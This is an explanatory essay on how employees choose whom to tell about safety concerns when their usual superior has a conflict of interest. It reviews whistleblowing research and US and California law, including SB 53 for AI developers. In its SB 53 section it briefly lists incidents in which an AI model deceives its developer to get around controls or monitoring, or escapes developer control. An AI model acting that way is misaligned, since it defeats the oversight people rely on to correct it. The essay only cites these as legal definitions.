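# Choosing whom to tell about a safety concern when the usual authority has a conflict of interest

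## What makes an authority conflicted, and who else could be told?

Employees often learn of a danger before anyone outside the organisation. An engineer may notice that a safety test was never run, or an accountant may find a hidden loss in the books. They would usually tell a supervisor, who can investigate, fix the problem or pass it upward. This works as long as the supervisor has no stake in the answer. If the supervisor made the decision in question, or would lose money or standing if the concern proved true, the employee has to find somebody else to tell. That choice affects whether anyone deals with the danger and what happens to the employee afterwards.

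Researchers mostly study this subject as whistleblowing. The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli wrote the standard definition in 1985. As quoted in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017), it covers current and former members of an organisation who reveal illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices "to persons or organizations that may be able to effect action". Hersh's review of the literature in *Whistleblowers* (2001) found that scholars disagree about whether a report that stays inside the company counts. The word "disclosure" avoids that disagreement. It means an insider's report of wrongdoing or danger to anyone who might act on it, including a manager in the same organisation. The recipient is the person or body the insider tells.

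A conflicted authority is a person or body that would normally receive the concern but had a part in the problem, benefits from silence, or reports to someone in either position. The term describes the authority's position and is not an accusation, because even a scrupulous manager is badly placed to judge a complaint about their own decision.

### Five kinds of conflict

One person can have several of these conflicts at once.

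1. The supervisor took the decision complained of. Example: a manager who signed off a product hears that the product is unsafe.
2. The recipient gains from a launch or from the share price. Example: a vice-president whose bonus depends on shipping in March learns in February that testing needs another two months.
3. The recipient reports to the person complained of. Example: a compliance officer has to investigate the chief executive who sets that officer's pay.
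4. The recipient owes a professional duty to the company and not to the employee, as in-house lawyers and human resources staff do. Example: a company lawyer hears an employee out, then uses the conversation to prepare the company's defence.
5. The recipient belongs to an institution that had a part in the problem. Example: a law firm reviews deals that the same firm approved a year earlier.

The most obvious conflict arises when the person receiving a complaint is the one who caused the problem, and employees complain to that person more often than one might expect. Rathke (2018), in *Whistles as Loud as their Recipients?*, reconstructed a case from 2001 in which German tax investigators complained that someone was obstructing their work. They first told the head of the tax office, who was responsible for the obstruction. Other recipients inside the administration, up to the state finance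 ministry, took no corrective action, and the investigators suffered retaliation, meaning punishment for a disclosure. Nothing changed until prosecutors, politicians and journalists became involved, and the state eventually dissolved the office. In a 1981 passage that Hersh cites, the philosopher Sissela Bok had warned that an open-door policy can become a trap if the people behind the door planned the abuse.

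The conflict over money and careers is less obvious, because a company often benefits from learning of a problem early, though its managers may not. *Sarbanes-Oxley's Structural Model to Encourage Corporate Whistleblowers* (Moberly, 2006) draws on the legal scholar Richard Painter's point that managers often lose their careers when misconduct comes out, while the organisation may suffer only a passing loss of reputation. A manager can therefore bury a report that would have helped the company.

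In-house lawyers and human resources staff may be honest, well disposed and uninvolved in the problem. But an in-house lawyer's client is the company, so the company normally decides what happens to the information. An employee who wants advice on their own position needs their own lawyer.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, contains a small safeguard against one of these conflicts. According to AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and share the disclosures it receives with their officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a disclosure with an officer or director who is accused in it, but the law does not expressly forbid them from doing so. The exception also does not cover an executive who is not accused but profits from the launch or works for the person accused.

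### Disagreement and ignorance are different problems

A supervisor who rejects a concern may simply disagree with it. Suppose a manager with no part in a release reads the test results and gives reasons for concluding that the risk is tolerable. The employee may think this is badly wrong, but nothing about the manager's role suggests a conflict of interest. Hersh notes that scientists have genuine disputes that involve no misconduct. The natural next step is more evidence or a second technical opinion.

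Lack of expertise calls for a different response than a conflict of interest does. A human resources officer or company director may not know whether a missing test matters, and may give a useless answer in good faith. A clear explanation or an adviser who knows the field can solve that problem. When the recipient has a conflict, better evidence can make things worse, because the stronger the case, the more the recipient stands to lose by admitting it.

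In practice, a conflict of interest is often mixed with honest disagreement and misunderstanding. The manager who approved a release has a stake in defending it, but may also sincerely believe that the skipped test was redundant, and may not understand what it measured. A fair way to tell these apart is to ask whether the manager would let someone without a stake look at the same evidence. Someone who honestly disagrees has little reason to refuse, though secrecy rules sometimes prevent sharing it.

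According to Hersh, malicious accusations in science appear to be rare, but sincere and mistaken ones do occur. In one study Hersh describes, 8% of scientists whom an inquiry had cleared of misconduct lost their jobs or did not have their contracts renewed, and the mental health of most of those cleared suffered. Employees who see real wrongdoing also often let it pass, partly because, as Moberly notes, people tend to perceive information as normal.

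### The possible recipients

An internal recipient is anyone inside the company who can receive a concern, from a manager to the board. An external recipient is a public body. The employee's own lawyers and outside researchers belong to neither group. Telling the press or the public directly is public disclosure.

| Recipient | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|
| Another manager, or the supervisor's superior | Reopen the decision, order the missing work or delay a release |
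| Ethics or compliance office, or an anonymous internal channel | Record the concern, start an inquiry and take it to people whom the employee cannot reach |
| In-house lawyers and human resources | Warn management that it is about to break the law or punish someone unlawfully |
| Board of directors, or its audit committee | Question executives, hire outside investigators and dismiss the chief executive |
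| Regulator | Demand documents, inspect, and impose penalties where a statute gives it that power |
| State attorney general | Investigate the company and take it to court |
| Legislative committee | Hold hearings, compel testimony and propose new law, though it cannot fine anyone |
| The employee's own lawyer | Advise in confidence and approach other recipients on the employee's behalf |
| Outside researchers | Check whether the technical concern holds up, without any power over the company |
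| Press and public | Bring pressure from many sides at once, in a way that nobody can take back |

The public bodies' powers vary with the subject. Under SB 53, for example, only California's attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, while the state's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. Whom an employee tells also affects how far the law protects them from retaliation.

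### Why some recipients get results

A recipient with many powers may still be of little use. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, Near and Miceli (1995) observed that nearly 40 American states had passed laws to protect whistleblowers, but hardly anyone had studied when whistleblowing gets wrongdoing stopped. They proposed a model for others to test. They count a disclosure as effective to the extent that the wrongful practice ends within a reasonable time, at least partly because of the disclosure. By that measure, a disclosure that leads to a long inquiry but no change is a failure.

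Three properties of the recipient matter in this account: credibility, or whether other people believe the recipient who takes the matter up; power, or the ability to make the organisation change course; and support, or willingness to back the person who came forward. As Vandekerckhove and Phillips summarise the proposition, a powerful recipient makes success more likely only if that recipient is also supportive. A sympathetic colleague in another department can offer support but has no power. A conflicted chief executive has good reason to withhold support and can use the power of the position to bury the report. Such conflicts are especially dangerous because the organisation chart still makes the conflicted authority look like the right person to tell.

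Some evidence supports the idea, but it is thin. Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe a 1998 study by Terry Dworkin and Melissa Baucus of 33 legal cases in which employers had fired whistleblowers. Those who had reported internally usually failed to stop the wrongdoing, partly because most had gone straight to managers who took part in it. Those who had reported externally more often prompted investigations and remedies. But the sample leaves out concerns that managers resolved without a legal dispute, so the study cannot show how often internal disclosure works.

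Vandekerckhove and Phillips examined 868 cases from a British advice line for people with concerns about their workplace. Callers typically raised their concern two or even three times inside the organisation before trying anyone outside, if they ever did, and tended to look for a more independent recipient each time. Many people seem to discover a conflict of interest only after reporting to someone who has one. Callers to an advice line are not typical of people who raise concerns, since those whose first attempt succeeded had less reason to ring.

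### How a disclosure gets lost on the way up

An employee may also choose a suitable recipient, but the concern may never reach them. Moberly explains how this happens in large companies. Directors, auditors and regulators are not involved in a company's daily work, so they depend on executives for most of what they know about it. When a concern passes up through management, each person along the way can block it or filter it, so that it arrives softened.

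Fraud is only one motive for keeping bad news from the board. Moberly cites a list of causes that the legal scholar John Coffee drew up in 1977, after an earlier wave of corporate scandals. Subordinates feel that they owe their loyalty to senior management, not the board, and believe that directors care only about hard numbers. They also suspect that everybody already knows and that the board would rather not be formally told about something ugly. Finally, the company's interests may differ from the career interests of the official who has the information.

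The cases come from the American accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. At Global Crossing, a telecommunications company, a vice-president for finance wrote to the chief ethics officer in August 2001 about improper accounting. Top executives blocked the complaint by never sending the letter to the board or the auditors.

Employees of Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, complained repeatedly about the off-balance-sheet entities at the centre of the fraud, some of which the company's own finance chief controlled. Their complaints never reached the board, which waived the company's code of ethics three times to allow the arrangements. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, took detailed warnings to the chief executive, Kenneth Lay. Lay gave the inquiry to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had approved many of the deals. When the directors eventually heard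 of the warnings, they also heard the firm's assurance that there was no problem, and none of them asked to see what Watkins had written.

Moberly contrasts this with the case of Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telecommunications company WorldCom. Cooper found illegal accounting in 2002 and reported it directly to the board. The board publicly admitted the manipulation and fired the finance chief, who had allegedly tried to stop the investigation. Moberly attributes the difference to Cooper bypassing the executives, whereas Watkins reported to one.

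The route surely explains much of the difference, but the cases also differ in other ways. Cooper ran internal audit, which lends weight to an accounting complaint, and a junior employee with the same facts might have been taken less seriously. Enron's board lacked information, but Moberly writes that it also never effectively questioned management about its financial practices, despite being independent on paper. Moberly thinks unfiltered information from employees might have forced it to, which is plausible but impossible to check. Near and Miceli's condition also applies at the top of a company, because a disclosure that reaches the board intact still needs directors who are willing to act on it.

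### An invented case

An engineer works at an AI developer in California. The company counts as a large frontier developer under SB 53 because it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law, which Digital Policy Alert lists as in force since 1 January 2026, requires such a company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In its framework, the company promises to run a particular safety test before each release. While reviewing the records of a model already on the market, the engineer finds that nobody ran the test. The engineer's manager approved the release. The engineer does not know whether the manager noticed the omission, whether anyone more senior agreed to it, or whether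 some other test covered the same danger. The company's normal procedure is to raise safety concerns with one's manager.

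## How does the choice of recipient change legal protection?

The engineer who found the missing test could take the same records to several offices, but American law would not protect each disclosure equally. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to punish the employee for making it. The United States has no single statute that protects everyone who reports wrongdoing at work. Congress and the states have passed many narrower ones (Britain and the European Union have general statutes, with their own conditions). Most of the American statutes specify which employees they protect, what the disclosure must be about and who must receive it. Someone who tells the wrong person can therefore go unprotected even if everything they report is true.

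The usual legal standard is reasonable belief, which means that a person with the same facts could believe the report true, even if it later proves wrong. An employee therefore often loses more protection by choosing the wrong recipient than by making an honest mistake about the facts.

### The list in Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of Enron. Section 806 forbids publicly traded companies to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass an employee for providing information about certain kinds of fraud. The official text on govinfo, the federal government's document archive, lists the recipients:

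- a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a person with supervisory authority over the employee, or someone else working for the employer who has authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate misconduct".

The words about "someone else working for the employer" allow an employee whose supervisor has a conflict of interest to go to an internal auditor or compliance officer instead and keep the protection, provided that person has the authority to investigate the matter. The list does not include state attorneys general, the employee's own lawyer, outside researchers or newspapers. A separate provision covers employees who file, testify in or assist with a legal proceeding about the same kinds of fraud.

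Protection also depends on what the disclosure is about. Section 806 covers mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and breaches of federal law on fraud against shareholders. Skipping a safety test is not in itself any of these, but it could become one if the engineer's company had publicly traded shares and had told investors that it ran the test before every release. It would then help the engineer to mention what the company told investors when reporting the skipped test, since a complaint only about safety might fall outside the statute.

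### Two auditors and a newspaper

Boeing fired two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, in 2007 for giving information to a reporter. According to Judge Silverman's opinion in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company* (2011), they worked in a group that tested the company's computer controls over financial reporting, and they alleged that managers pressed the auditors to rate those controls as effective. From February 2007 they complained to management, mainly about outside contractors who helped design the controls and then helped audit them.

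In April a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* left both men phone messages. Neither replied at first, because they hoped management and human resources would resolve the problem. Neumann talked to the reporter in late May, after she turned up at his home, and later sent her the text of a manager's email. Tides forwarded her work emails and internal documents in July, after a performance review he considered unfair. The newspaper published its article on 17 July. Boeing had been monitoring the two men's computers and email accounts, and dismissed them that autumn.

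Most of the emails Tides forwarded recorded concerns he had already raised inside the company. Section 806 covers complaints to managers about suspected fraud, so he had already reported much of the same material to recipients the statute lists, months earlier. But Boeing cited the release of company information and the contact with the press in its dismissal letters, and the appeals court held that the statute did not protect his disclosures to the press.

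The auditors pointed out that Section 806 also covers an employee who "causes" information to reach a listed recipient, and argued that a newspaper story may well reach Congress or a regulator. Silverman rejected this reading because it would protect a disclosure to almost anybody, which would make the list pointless. He wrote that Congress could have listed the media or protected "any disclosure", as it did for federal employees. An advocacy group, the National Whistleblowers Center, suggested that the separate provision on legal proceedings might cover the press. The judges declined to consider that because the auditors had not brought their claims under that provision.

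The court's jurisdiction includes California, where many AI developers have their offices. Its reading of the statute's text seems right, but the result is hard on employees who have already tried the internal route without success, because the statute makes no allowance for that attempt.

### Better terms for telling the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, gives more generous protection than Sarbanes-Oxley to a smaller group. It defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws. If the information leads to a successful enforcement action, that person can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. Dodd-Frank also offers better remedies for retaliation, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018) sets out. An employee can sue in federal court straight away, has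 six years by default to do so, and can recover double back pay. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee must first complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and recovers ordinary back pay with interest. Both laws allow a court to order the employer to reinstate the employee.

According to SCOTUSblog, Paul Somers, an employee of the data-centre owner Digital Realty, complained to senior management about his supervisor. He alleged that the company fired him shortly afterwards. Sarbanes-Oxley protects such internal reports if they concern certain kinds of fraud, but the law firm Goodwin notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) that he missed the law's 180-day deadline and sued about seven months after the alleged retaliation. He was left with a claim under Dodd-Frank, but he had never reported his concerns to the SEC.

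The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers, although SEC regulations extended the protection against retaliation to people who had reported only inside their companies, and two lower courts had let his case go ahead. Congress had defined "whistleblower" for the whole section, and a person who had told only the company did not meet that definition. The justices added that this fit the law's purpose of getting people to tell the SEC.

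The federal government objected that the same retaliation would be punished or not depending on whether the employee had filed a separate report. The justices accepted that this would happen and thought it understandable, since Congress was rewarding people who did what it wanted. Another objection was that professional rules can require auditors and lawyers to report internally before they report outside, leaving them without Dodd-Frank protection in the meantime. The court answered that Congress may have thought Sarbanes-Oxley gave them enough protection.

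Under the ruling, an employee can keep both kinds of protection fairly simply by reporting a securities violation to the SEC as well as to a supervisor. Dodd-Frank then protects the employee even if the employer retaliates only for the report to the supervisor. The SEC report has to come before the retaliation, though, so an employee who waits until the dismissal has probably waited too long. Goodwin's lawyers warned that the decision might encourage employees to skip internal reporting altogether, and it certainly gives them a reason not to report only internally.

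### Telling the person who did it

For about a decade, federal employees who took a concern to the manager responsible for the problem could find themselves without any protection.

Kenneth Huffman was an assistant inspector general at the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that oversees the federal civil service. He wrote four memos to his supervisor, the inspector general Patrick McFarland. Some of the complaints were about McFarland himself, including an allegation that he had improperly chosen someone in advance for a senior post. Others were about colleagues, one of whom had allegedly told three auditors to falsify their job applications. Huffman lost his position and claimed that this was because of the memos.

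The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protected "any disclosure" by a federal employee of suspected lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or serious danger to the public. In *Kenneth Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management* (2001), Huffman argued that this included complaints made to the supervisor responsible for the wrongdoing. Judge Dyk disagreed, because to disclose is to reveal something hidden, and a wrongdoer already knows what he did. Dyk also warned that if every complaint to a supervisor about the supervisor's own decisions counted, almost any employee facing discipline could claim to be a whistleblower.

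The court held that a complaint about a colleague can be protected even if the supervisor who receives it lacks the authority to correct the conduct, since any supervisor can pass the matter up. Disclosures to the press could also be protected, so a federal employee could have protection for telling a newspaper about a supervisor's conduct but not for raising it with that supervisor.

When Huffman's case was before the Merit Systems Protection Board, in *Kenneth D. Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management*, the board's vice chair, Beth Slavet, wrote that existing precedents wrongly forced employees who suspected a supervisor to go outside the chain of command. Five days after the court's ruling, the head of the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, the agency that defends federal whistleblowers, voiced concern about it in *Special Counsel Expresses Concern Over Court's Narrow Interpretation of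 the Whistleblower Protection* (2001).

Congress took eleven years to change the rule. Under the *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*, a disclosure no longer loses protection because the employee made it to a supervisor or to someone who took part in the wrongdoing, because someone had already revealed the information, or because the employee did not put it in writing. The Act also addresses Dyk's worry about ordinary workplace arguments. A complaint about a lawful policy decision does not count as a disclosure unless the employee reasonably believes that it shows lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, serious danger or another of the listed wrongs. A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reach the same conclusion.

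The 2012 Act covers federal employees, except those at the FBI and several intelligence agencies. It does not protect an engineer at a private company. But Dyk's argument had spread to California, where it came up in a dispute over a bartender's wages.

In April 2014, a bartender whom the courts call A.C.R. told the owner of the Orange County nightclub where she worked that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. California's Labor Code forbids retaliation for disclosing a suspected violation of law, and the state's labour commissioner sued on that basis. The state's Court of Appeal held that A.C.R. had disclosed nothing, because the owner obviously knew whether he had paid her. It relied on an earlier Californian case that had relied on *Huffman*.

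The California Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023). Justice Liu explained that "disclose" can also mean to make something openly known, whether or not the listener already knows it. For example, California home sellers have to disclose whether a house has an oven and a patio, even though a buyer can see them. Liu also noted that Congress had since rejected the federal precedents behind the narrower reading. In California, an employee who confronts the person responsible for a suspected violation of law can therefore still claim protection, if that person has authority over the employee or the authority to investigate or correct the violation.

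Sarbanes-Oxley probably also protects an employee who reports wrongdoing to a supervisor who took part in it. Section 806 covers information provided to a supervisor and makes no exception for one who was involved. Congress used the phrase "provide information" in that section, so the argument in *Huffman* from the dictionary definition of "disclose" has little force. Judge Dyk thought it significant in *Huffman* that Congress had not chosen a broader word, such as "report", for federal employees.

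Legal protection for telling the wrongdoer does not make the wrongdoer a good choice. In an earlier Californian case that Liu discusses, an assistant sheriff had confronted the county sheriff about the sheriff's own misconduct. The county argued that the sheriff might be the last person willing to do anything about it. The court protected the assistant sheriff anyway and left it to the legislature to address that oddity. The county's concern about effectiveness was reasonable, but an employee often learns who is responsible only by asking, and it would be harsh to withdraw protection from someone who asked the wrong manager in good faith.

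### Where each statute applies

The table compares the four laws, assuming that the employee works for an employer the law covers and reports something within its subject.

| Law | Supervisor or internal investigator | SEC | Other federal agencies and Congress | State attorney general | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Yes, if an investigator has authority over such misconduct | Yes | Yes | Not listed | No |
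| Dodd-Frank | Only if the employee has also told the SEC | Yes | Only if the employee has also told the SEC | Not listed | No |
| Whistleblower Protection Act, as amended in 2012 (federal employees) | Yes, even if that person took part | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the information is legally secret | Yes, unless the information is legally secret |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5(b) | Yes, even if that person already knows | Yes | Yes for agencies, and for testimony to a public body holding an inquiry | Yes | Not listed |

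An employee who is not covered by one law in the table may still be covered by another. For example, section 806 does not cover an employee of a publicly traded company in California who reports suspected fraud to the state attorney general, but the state's Labor Code does. None of the private-sector laws in the table covers disclosures to the press.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

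Even if the law protects an employee from dismissal, the employer may still be able to sue over the information disclosed. Staff at technology companies usually sign confidentiality agreements, and safety test records may well contain trade secrets. Two federal rules limit what an employer can do about such a disclosure, and both depend on who receives it.

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rest of the contract still applies. The rule would not have helped Tides and Neumann with Boeing's ban on releasing company information to the media, and it does not allow an employee to show test records to an outside researcher.

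The trade-secret immunity that Congress added to federal law in 2016, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), covers more recipients. It protects an employee from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer. These recipients include state attorneys general, whom section 806 does not list. They also include the employee's own lawyer, which helps an employee who needs to show a lawyer the documents before deciding where else to take them. The immunity also covers documents that an employee files in court under seal.

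The employee must also make the disclosure to an official or lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This is a difficulty for safety concerns because a dangerous practice can be legal. Our engineer is in a better position than most because the company published a promise to run the test, and California law requires it to keep that promise. A colleague who only thought the promised tests were too weak would have a harder time pointing to a violation.

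The immunity applies to liability under trade secret law. It does not prohibit the employer from dismissing the employee, who still needs an anti-retaliation statute for that protection. Its wording also does not expressly rule out a claim for breach of contract.

### What the protection is worth

Laws against retaliation rarely prevent a dismissal, but they give the employee a claim afterwards, which the employee has to prove. According to Silverman, an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley must show that they made a protected disclosure, that the employer knew or suspected they had made it, that they were treated unfavourably, and that the circumstances suggest the disclosure contributed to that treatment. The employer can then avoid liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated the employee the same way without the disclosure.

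Reporting anonymously makes it harder for a manager to retaliate, but if the manager guesses who made the report, the employee has to prove that the manager guessed. A dated email to a named compliance officer is riskier to send but much easier to produce in court.

Trevor Murray's case shows that the burden of proof can give employees little comfort, even though Congress meant it to favour them. Murray was a research strategist at the Swiss bank UBS, and SEC rules required his reports to be independent. According to Justia's summary of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), he told his supervisor that two leaders of the bank's trading desk were pressing him to make his reports support their business strategies. The supervisor told him not to alienate the trading desk and to write what the business wanted. The supervisor later recommended removing Murray from his post, despite having recently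 given him a strong review. UBS fired Murray in early 2012, about a month after his second complaint.

A jury found for Murray. The appeals court in New York threw out the verdict because the jury had not been asked to find that UBS acted with retaliatory intent. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the statute does not require that finding. An employee has to show that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the dismissal, but not that the employer bore any ill will. This helps employees a good deal, because managers seldom put their anger at a whistleblower in writing.

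A year later Murray lost the verdict again. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), two of the three Second Circuit judges held that this was too loose, because the disclosure must have actually helped cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower. The whistleblowing then affects the process of dismissal, even if it played no part in the reason. The distinction is logical enough, but it is less clear that the wording would have misled a jury that had heard about the supervisor's conduct, and the third judge dissented.

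The ruling wiped out an award of $903,300 and spared UBS $1.77 million in legal bills (Insurance Journal, 2025). Murray asked the Supreme Court to step in again, arguing that the new test was out of line with other courts and would stop employees from relying on evidence such as the timing of a dismissal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The justices declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). Almost fourteen years after losing his job, Murray had no award, although he had won before a jury and a unanimous Supreme Court. The appeals court had not found that UBS acted lawfully and had sent the case back for further proceedings.

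His case matters beyond banking because Congress has used the same two-step burden of proof in whistleblower laws for various industries. The Second Circuit acknowledged that other appeals courts had described a contributing factor in the broader terms, but said that none of those cases concerned the wording of jury instructions and few concerned Sarbanes-Oxley. For now, an employee's chances may depend partly on where the case is heard.

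Murray at least reached a jury, which few early claimants did. In 2007, Moberly published a study of how the Department of Labor had decided Sarbanes-Oxley claims in the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial investigation and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. Moberly attributed much of this to officials who read the statute strictly and sometimes misapplied it. The figures exclude employees whose employers settled and are two decades old, so they are a poor guide to anyone's odds in 2026. They do show that most people who invoke a law can get nothing from it, even when its written protections seem strong.

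## Whom can staff at American AI developers tell with legal protection?

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries staff at AI developers is legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million of vested OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little help. California has since extended protection to reports of some lawful dangers, but only for some of the people who might notice them.

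### What safety staff can report under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the state's Labor Code. They apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and they protect a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For this purpose a critical safety incident is any of the following:

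- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

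It is unclear how many people this covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that anyone in information security helps protect the weights, so a broad reading could cover much of a company's staff. A narrow reading might include only the team that handles catastrophic risks. The engineer who found the missing test reviews safety records, so is probably covered, but a court may have to decide borderline cases.

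Employees may not know whether their employer is a frontier developer, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026 the Institute could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. The list has very probably grown since.

A covered employee can report either of two things, given reasonable cause to believe it. One is that the developer has broken SB 53's rules on transparency. The other is that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of these things:

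- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

Covered employees can report a foreseeable risk, so they need not wait for any harm. The San Francisco Public Press reported that employees would mostly have to wait until someone had died or been injured, but this seems to be a misreading, since the list of incidents determines who counts as a covered employee. Judging the size of the risk is a more serious obstacle, because few engineers could say whether a flaw might kill 30 people or 300. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball", which overstates the burden a little, since a reasonable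 belief is enough.

### The four permitted recipients

SB 53 protects these disclosures if the covered employee makes them to:

- the attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

Under SB 53, an engineer whose manager has a conflict of interest can go to a more senior executive or a suitable colleague in safety, or can tell the attorney general without trying either first. The colleague must be a covered employee, so a compliance officer or human resources investigator with no responsibility for safety incidents may not qualify. This matters when the danger breaks no law and SB 53 is the employee's only protection.

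The state's Office of Emergency Services is not on the list either, although companies must send it their incident reports. The press is also not on the list, even if the danger is imminent. Developers may not use contracts to stop covered employees from telling the listed recipients. A rule like that would have limited what OpenAI could ask Kokotajlo to sign, but it would not have freed him to warn the public.

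SB 53 does not define "federal authority". A federal regulator clearly qualifies, but *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) found it unclear whether a member of Congress does, and the Institute for Law & AI also has doubts. The legislature told courts to construe the statute liberally, which favours including Congress. But "authority" more naturally describes a body that can order something done, and courts tend to hold whistleblowers to the wording of such lists, as they did with Boeing's two auditors. A committee that can compel testimony fits the term better than one member's office does. An employee who tells either about a danger that breaks no law runs a real risk of being unprotected.

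Luskin also asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It must mean California's, because SB 53 requires the same official to report each year to the state legislature on the disclosures received. The federal attorney general would presumably count as a federal authority anyway.

### The older law for all employees

The California Legislature's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) protects employees in any industry who have reasonable cause to believe that their information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. They can report it to any government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to deal with the violation. They can also give information to a public body that is holding an inquiry. An employee who tells a congressional committee about lawbreaking therefore has stronger protection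 than under SB 53, at least once the committee has opened an inquiry.

SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who are not "covered employees" and lets them use it to report breaches of SB 53 itself, so the duties SB 53 places on companies matter to staff as much as its whistleblower sections do. A large frontier developer must follow its published framework and must not make a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

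An accountant at the engineer's company who learned of the missing test could therefore report it to the attorney general, the Office of Emergency Services or a senior executive, without having to show that the omission could kill anyone. Awkwardly, this also means that staff at a company with a vague framework have less to report.

Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish someone for refusing to take part in a violation, or because it suspects they are about to disclose one. It also protects employees whose family members have made a disclosure. The Institute criticises SB 53 for leaving families out, which it says strongly deters disclosure in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. This omission matters only when a danger breaks no law, since section 1102.5 protects family members in other cases.

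Section 1102.5 does not apply to action an employer takes against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. The federal trade-secret immunity does not forbid a dismissal, so an employer might argue that it fired someone for sending out test records, not for reporting a violation. The whistleblower sections of SB 53 contain no such exception, which puts a covered employee in a stronger position. Anyone else would benefit from legal advice before attaching documents to a report.

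### Who has no protection in California

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, but amendments in September 2025 removed that protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, that auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) had lost protection as a result. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

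Some contract workers may still have a claim. Section 1102.5 counts a "client employer" (broadly, a business that uses workers supplied by a labour contractor) as an employer, so an agency worker may be able to sue the AI developer as well as the agency. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think a good lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers certain contractors, and the Institute suggests this could apply to those who work full-time for one company on long contracts. A self-employed tester with several clients has a much weaker case.

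Outside evaluation organisations are even more exposed, because a developer can end their contract without dismissing anybody. Ganz and Koch add that a non-disclosure agreement can forbid evaluators from taking a concern to the developer's board, a regulator or the public. They consider these organisations the best placed to oversee models because evaluators do not share the company's incentives. An evaluator depends on the developer for access, and perhaps for its next contract, but it usually has less to gain from a launch than the manager who approved it.

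Neither section protects employees in other roles who report a danger when no law has been broken. Suppose an engineer on the sales team sees evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company has fully followed its framework. A safety engineer would be protected in reporting this to the attorney general, but the sales engineer would not. The sales engineer might persuade a covered employee to look at the evidence and report it, though that conversation is not clearly protected either. Luskin also notes that California's courts let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy.

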